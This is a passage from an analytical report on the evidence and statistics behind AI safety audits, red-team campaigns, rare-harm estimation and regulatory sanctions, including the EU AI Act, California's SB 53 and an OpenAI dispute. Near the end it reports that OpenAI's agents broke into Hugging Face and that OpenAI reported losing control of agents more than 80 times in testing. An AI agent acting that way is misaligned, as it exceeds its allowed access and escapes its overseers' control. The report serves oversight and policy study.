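A clean result is therefore most valuable when the test usually catches unsafe models and seldom flags safe ones. The table applies the formula to the 520 prompts and to a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, adapting their approach to its answers. Kaur's campaign rates are illustrative, not measured.

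| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio if clean | Chance of a violation, from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% | 41% | 23% | 0.77 | 3.9% |
| One campaign that breaks most models | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| One campaign that breaks mainly unsafe models | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| Three independent campaigns of the same kind | 90% each | 10% each | 0.001 | 0.007% |

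The two kinds of campaign succeed equally often against unsafe models, but a failed attack means little if the same attack usually works on safe models too. Readers therefore need to know how often an attack succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones, and evaluators who report only the rate for unsafe models leave this out. At the harm rates in the first row, an auditor would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match the evidence from one clean result in a campaign that succeeds mainly against unsafe models. Improving the test can therefore be a much better use of money than adding prompts.

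Auditors could easily overstate how much such campaigns prove. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. For a second trial, a different team should start again without seeing the first team's work. A positive control will overstate the detection rate if the audited model recognises the test. The false-positive rate may be harder to measure, because the auditor needs models that it has good reason to consider safe.

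### What a developer can prove about rare harms

When the developer has the burden of proof, clean tests may be enough for harms that unsafe models produce in about 1% of responses, but not for rare, severe harms. For a harm rate of one in a million, an L of 100 and even odds, a developer would need about 9.2 million independent clean prompts. It might be able to afford the computing, but would struggle to find millions of realistic requests for help with a weapon that were not variations on one another. Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 prompts and concludes that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms too rare to test within that limit, and rely on other evidence.

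One option is to test each safeguard separately. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 requests, and a filter blocks all of 300 harmful answers from other sources. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.1% for the model and 1% for the filter, so harmful answers should reach users at most once in 100,000 requests. These 3,300 trials give at least 90% confidence in that figure, while testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 requests for a 95% bound. But the calculation holds only if the 300 answers resemble those the model would give when it fails. If an attacker persuades the model to answer in code, for instance, the same trick may get the answer past the filter.

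An auditor with access to a model's weights can also estimate the rate of rare harms from fewer answers. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected their estimates for that change. Suppose 30% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 3,000 times less probable from the original model. The original's harm rate is then 30% ÷ 3,000, or 0.01%. The researchers could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. They have tested this only on small models and single exchanges so far. Each estimate also applies to a particular prompt, so it doesn't cover requests that nobody thought to try.

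Other methods have narrower uses. Nazeri and colleagues search a model's possible answers to a prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The total is a proven minimum for the harm rate, so it can help a regulator show a violation but not help a developer show compliance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the weights. It approaches a rare behaviour in stages and multiplies their probabilities, so four stages with a 10% chance each would give 0.01%. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied excessively long and repetitive answers and used artificially generated prompts. They warn that their results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

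A developer could also offer evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, such as poor results after training designed to bring it out. That is another clean result, so the auditor needs to know how often such training reveals the ability in models that have it. Monitoring a limited release would provide far more real requests than any test, but it is a poor way to learn about irreversible harms. Kaur has not calculated likelihood ratios for evidence such as studies of a model's internals or trials of how much it helps people. For now, a regulator would have to weigh such evidence by judgement, probably in a safety case.

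### Wording a clean finding

An auditor should first separate what it tested from what it did not. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 safety claims from developers' documents and found that prompts could test only 29. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or the developer's own evaluation process. The available prompts did not cover two of the claims about refusing requests, so the researchers listed those two as "not covered" instead of reporting that they had found no counterexample.

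A clean result can also be too weak to be worth citing. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns content moderation, recommends three possible outcomes: a finding, no finding and uninformative. Evaluators should set the boundary between the last two before they collect the data. In the running example, the regulator could decide that a clean result counts as evidence only if its likelihood ratio is 0.19 or lower. It would then report 520 clean prompts as uninformative about a harm rate of 0.1%, but as evidence against a rate of 1%. Kaur's calculation shows that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm, if present, would be common, so *Accounting for Trust and Safety* goes too far when it describes the absence of a finding as uninformative in general.

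The report should give exact counts and state what was counted. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. According to Kaur, the company sampled five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine developers' disclosures.

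For an invented audit, a suitable finding might read:

> We sent 520 requests, based on 130 templates, to version 4.2 of the model with its filters on. None produced usable instructions for a weapon. If the requests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate for requests of this kind is 0.57%. If only the templates were independent, it is 2.3%. The same procedure flagged 9 of 10 models that we had trained to give such instructions and 1 of 10 that we believe are safe. We tested only in English and did not retrain the model. Our result does not show that the model cannot give such instructions, or that the rate is low enough for a harm this severe.

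## Moving from a suspicious result to a sanction

A suspicious result is usually too weak to justify punishing a developer, and a clean result often isn't enough to clear one. In the invented example, a flag raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 30%. A regulator whose only option was a fine would have to do nothing, so regulators need smaller steps that gather more evidence or limit harm during the investigation.

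### A ladder of responses

The table extends the invented costs from earlier to eight responses. The required probability comes from the cost rule, and the likelihood ratio assumes a base rate of 5%.

| Response | Can the regulator undo it? | Cost if the developer complied | Harm prevented if it did not | Required probability | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Little to undo | $1 million | $40 million | 2.4% | 0.48 |
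| Request for information | Yes, unless secrets leak | $2 million | $38 million | 5% | 1 |
| Inspection with fuller access | Yes, unless secrets leak | $5 million | $45 million | 10% | 2.1 |
| One-month hold on a release | Yes, but the lost month is gone | $20 million | $60 million | 25% | 6.3 |
| Corrective measure | Mostly | $30 million | $45 million | 40% | 13 |
| Public finding of violation | Only in part, because reputations recover slowly | $60 million | $40 million | 60% | 29 |
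| Finding and a fine | The money, but not the reputation | $100 million | $50 million | 67% | 38 |
| Permanent withdrawal from the market | Hardly | $900 million | $300 million | 75% | 57 |

A request for information needs a likelihood ratio of only 1, so the regulator can send one to every developer without suspecting any of them. A single flag is enough for an inspection or a short hold. A second flag from the same test adds less evidence than it seems to if some compliant models have a lasting trait that triggers the test. With the earlier figures for such a trait, two flags bring the probability of noncompliance to 49%, which supports a corrective measure but not a finding.

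The regulator doesn't have to go through the steps in order. If an auditor sees a model write a working cyberweapon that the rules forbid, a re-test would only waste time.

The evidence needed to withdraw a model, and so the place of withdrawal on the ladder of sanctions, depends on the danger. If withdrawal would prevent $10 billion of damage instead of $300 million, the required probability of a violation drops from 75% to about 8%. At 8%, the developer is still very likely to have complied, so the regulator should begin with a temporary withdrawal and describe it as a precaution. A public finding of a violation must still meet at least the balance of probabilities, whatever the costs.

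### Acting before the proof is complete

Courts already accept weaker evidence for urgent orders than for final judgments. In 1986, the American judge Richard Posner expressed the test for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial, as a formula. The court should grant the order if

P × harm to the applicant without the order > (1 − P) × harm to the defendant from the order

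where P is the chance that the applicant will win at trial. This is the cost rule again, except that the court counts only harm that the final judgment could not repair. That favours a short hold, which does little permanent damage if it turns out to be mistaken.

The case for a hold weakens with time. Suppose a second month's hold costs a compliant developer $60 million, because its customers start signing long contracts with rivals, and again prevents $60 million of harm. The required probability is then 50%, up from 25% for the first month. A regulator should therefore need better evidence to renew a hold than to impose it.

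European law contains some suitable safeguards. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the European Commission can order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement on first examination. The measures must have an end date, which the Commission can extend. The AI Act applies a rule from EU product law to providers of general-purpose models, who must normally get at least ten working days to respond before authorities take a measure against them. In urgent cases, authorities can act first but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

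A regulator of frontier AI should also restrict only the dangerous function or group of users where that is enough, give written reasons, and avoid publicly suggesting guilt. A judge should be able to lift the restriction within days. Without such limits, a temporary measure can become a punishment, as the skier Juha Lallukka's suspension did.

Florida's attorney general has already applied for a temporary injunction that would, among other requirements, stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order could cost far more than a one-month hold on one release. Under the cost rule, the state would need either stronger evidence or a greater threatened harm to justify it.

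### The EU's powers

The Commission can learn of a possible violation through a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool or a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports enforcement. The AI Act then gives the Commission powers that resemble the ladder.

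| Article | Power over providers of general-purpose models | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | The information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request steps to comply or to reduce a risk | The step is necessary and appropriate; to require risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
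| 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules, or defied a request or measure, intentionally or negligently |

Although withdrawing a model is the most drastic measure, the express condition for it is looser than the one for ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect stronger grounds for permanently withdrawing a model than for requiring a new filter.

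The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act requires intent or negligence, so it is more lenient than the anti-doping rules, which impose strict liability.

These articles don't specify an error rate, a standard of proof, or who has to prove an infringement. In competition cases, EU courts require the Commission to prove the infringement, and they give the company the benefit of any doubt. They would probably treat fines under the AI Act the same way. But the provider has the burden of proof on some narrower matters, such as rebutting the presumption that a very large model poses systemic risk.

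Some infringements are much easier to prove than others. The Commission can show that a provider never published a required summary of its training data just by looking for it, but it may need months of testing to show that a provider did too little about the risk of cyberattacks, and it has to defend its tests. Early enforcement will therefore probably focus on missing documents, even though the other violations could do more harm.

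### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so no auditor has to decide whether the developer complied.

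Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. SB 53 doesn't specify an error rate or a standard of proof for penalties, so California's default rule for civil cases applies, and the Attorney General has to prove a violation on the balance of probabilities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties to disclose. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU's cap of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow a fine of €900 million for a company with €30 billion in turnover.

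Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has started with the auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

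California's working groups could require auditors to report their tests' error rates. They could also specify whether auditors must show that the developer complied or only report that they found no violation, since a law that requires only an annual audit allows either. Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would put testing requirements into federal law.

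The main federal commitment so far is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. It describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and no federal supervisor. It also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, which methods to use or whether to publish the results. A company could therefore honour the accord by hiring an auditor whose tests almost never flag anything.

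### Accusations so far

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

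These were requests for information, which come before any formal proceedings and don't show that a company broke the law. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request but faces a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission should clarify which rule applies here, because a company's silence is weak evidence if it had no duty to reply.

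The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project claimed that this classification required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release.

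OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests.

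Much of this dispute is about what the framework means. The Midas Project's reading would require the state to show only that the safeguards were missing, while OpenAI's would also require it to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI can't definitively prove that the model lacked this autonomy, but that objection would matter only if OpenAI had the burden of proof.

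OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold but was treating the model as if it had. It did not take the same precaution with autonomy. A framework should specify what the company will do when the evidence is unclear, and a regulator could require this without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

The ambiguity also makes a penalty harder to justify, because courts are often reluctant to punish someone under an unclear rule. But OpenAI wrote this rule and could have clarified it before the release. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover a failure to follow the framework. The best first response would probably be an order to clarify the wording, with penalties for later breaches.

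The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and does not appear to have announced a finding since. In July, Fortune (2026) reported another allegation, which did not confirm the first. Some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment, this time for models in large-scale internal use.

A separate case has gone further. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), he said his office wanted to determine whether OpenAI had failed in its responsibilities. He sued on November 16. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, according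 to CNA's *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*.

The lawsuit accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

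No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the complaint. California wants court orders, the return of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The state says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders and the return of profits matter much more.

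OpenAI acknowledges that its agents carried out the attack, so the false-positive rate of a test has little bearing on this case. The parties disagree about what OpenAI should have foreseen and whether it misled the public. The state also relies on incidents that OpenAI reported itself. If reporting incidents mainly supplies evidence for a lawsuit, other developers may search less thoroughly for them. A regulator can reduce this risk by lowering penalties for violations that a company reports promptly and raising them for those it hides.

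### When the auditor depends on the company

An auditor who wants another contract may soften an unwelcome result. Suppose the auditor in the running example quietly drops half of its flags, whether or not they are right. The detection rate falls from 80% to 40% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 5%. The flags it does report still have a likelihood ratio of 8. But the chance that an unflagged developer is in violation rises from 1.2% to 3.2%, so clean results, which companies most want to advertise, become less reliable.

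A company can also choose the auditor most likely to clear it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

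An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports this kind of reform. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a scheme that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The scheme changed several things at once, so the central pool may not account for all of the improvement. Re-measuring is also harder in AI audits that depend on judgement.

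Evaluators can depend on a company for access as well as payment. Transluce's assessment is unpaid but still depends on the access that OpenAI allows. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave evaluators full editorial control. A group would have less to fear from publishing bad news if the company could not shut it out without stating a reason.

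An independent assessor's test can still be inaccurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center also warned that companies tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. Both points give regulators further reason to inspect some of the auditors' work.

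### Penalties for violations that are hard to prove

The harder a violation is to prove, the larger the penalty has to be to deter it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, studies a related problem in contract law. A company sells work done with AI, such as a legal review, and promises that its staff can take over if the AI fails. The customer can't see whether they really could, so the company pledges to pay a sum L if the work fails and the customer can prove it. If a failure costs the customer v and the chance of proving it is θ, the pledge covers the expected loss only if

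L ≥ v ÷ θ

Bauer calls the underlying chance of proof "provability". In Bauer's model, the chance falls when the AI that checks the work shares a base model with the AI that produced it, because both may make the same mistake. If provability is 85% and this overlap removes 40% of it, θ is 51% and the pledge must be almost twice the loss. The same concern applies to an auditor that uses AI to analyse evidence. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

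Courts may refuse to enforce a pledge that large. Bauer assumes that American courts enforce no more than the actual loss, so a pledge there can never make up for imperfect proof. English courts may enforce more if the pledge protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they will recognise the customer's interest in capable staff only if people already expect courts to enforce pledges large enough to signal that capability, so expectations are partly self-fulfilling. With Bauer's figures for England, the enforceable amount settles at the loss itself if people initially expect less than about 1.77 times the loss, and at four times the loss if they expect more.

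The model rests on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and a single ruling against it would remove the higher outcome in that country. The provability figures for four kinds of work, from 78% to 85%, are assumed, and no standard procedure exists for measuring provability. Software has verified part of the mathematics but can't verify whether courts behave as the model assumes. The paper discloses that Bauer also runs a compliance firm.

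The model concerns payments between companies, but its division by θ also applies to fines. Suppose a developer saves $50 million by breaking a rule, and the regulator has a 25% chance of detecting and proving the violation. The fine would need to be at least $200 million to remove the expected profit, before allowing for false accusations. SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would be too low even if proof were certain, although a lawsuit could involve several violations and damage the company's reputation. The EU's cap would be high enough for the company with a turnover of €30 billion.

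A regulator can also make violations easier to prove by requiring developers to keep logs. If this doubled the chance of proof from 25% to 50%, a fine of $100 million would offset the same profit as a fine of $200 million did before. Requiring logs is usually better than lowering the standard of proof, because good logs also help compliant developers clear themselves.

### A worked protocol

A regulator could combine these steps as follows in the running example of 200 developers. All the rates are invented.

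1. **Rules.** Before the first test, the regulator publishes the requirement, the scoring method, both thresholds and the costs behind them. Each developer must preserve the tested version of its model and specified logs.
2. **Screen.** The regulator tests every developer once, using a screening threshold that 90% of violators and 20% of compliant developers cross. It doesn't publish the names of the 47 it flags.
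3. **Re-test.** A second team runs four new tests on each flagged developer, using secret questions, and counts every result. Only 1% of compliant developers cross the stricter threshold by chance, but another 3% have a lasting trait that triggers both the screen and the re-test.
4. **Hold and inspection.** The regulator can hold a release for one month while inspectors examine logs and interview staff. A judge can lift the hold at any time, and the regulator needs stronger evidence to renew it.
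5. **Right of reply.** The developer sees the evidence and has ten working days to answer it. A neutral expert checks any secret questions on its behalf. Together, the inspection and replies clear 90% of the remaining compliant developers and, wrongly, 10% of the remaining violators.
6. **Finding.** Officials who did not run the investigation decide the case. The regulator has to prove the violation to a standard of 75%, and the officials give written reasons. The size of any fine depends on the developer's fault. If the proof falls short, they make no finding and end the hold.
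7. **Appeal.** An independent tribunal can review the thresholds and error rates as well as the procedure. The developer doesn't pay the fine until the appeal ends, but a safety restriction can continue if the tribunal agrees.

| Stage | Compliant developers still under suspicion | Violators still under suspicion | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| After the screen | 38 | 9 | 19% |
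| After the re-test | 6.0 | 8.8 | 59% |
| After the inspection and replies | 0.6 | 7.9 | 93% |

After the re-test, the evidence supports a hold but falls just short of the 60% required for a public finding. Holding all the remaining developers' releases for a month would cost the six compliant ones about $120 million and prevent about $530 million of harm by the violators. After the inspection and replies, the evidence is strong enough for a fine.

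Before appeals, the regulator would falsely accuse about three compliant developers every five years and miss about two violations a year. Most of the false accusations would come from the lasting trait, which the re-test can't expose. The inspection is therefore the most important safeguard for compliant developers, but its 90% rates are the least certain figures in the example. A regulator should measure them before relying on them, for instance by giving inspectors some cases whose answers it already knows.
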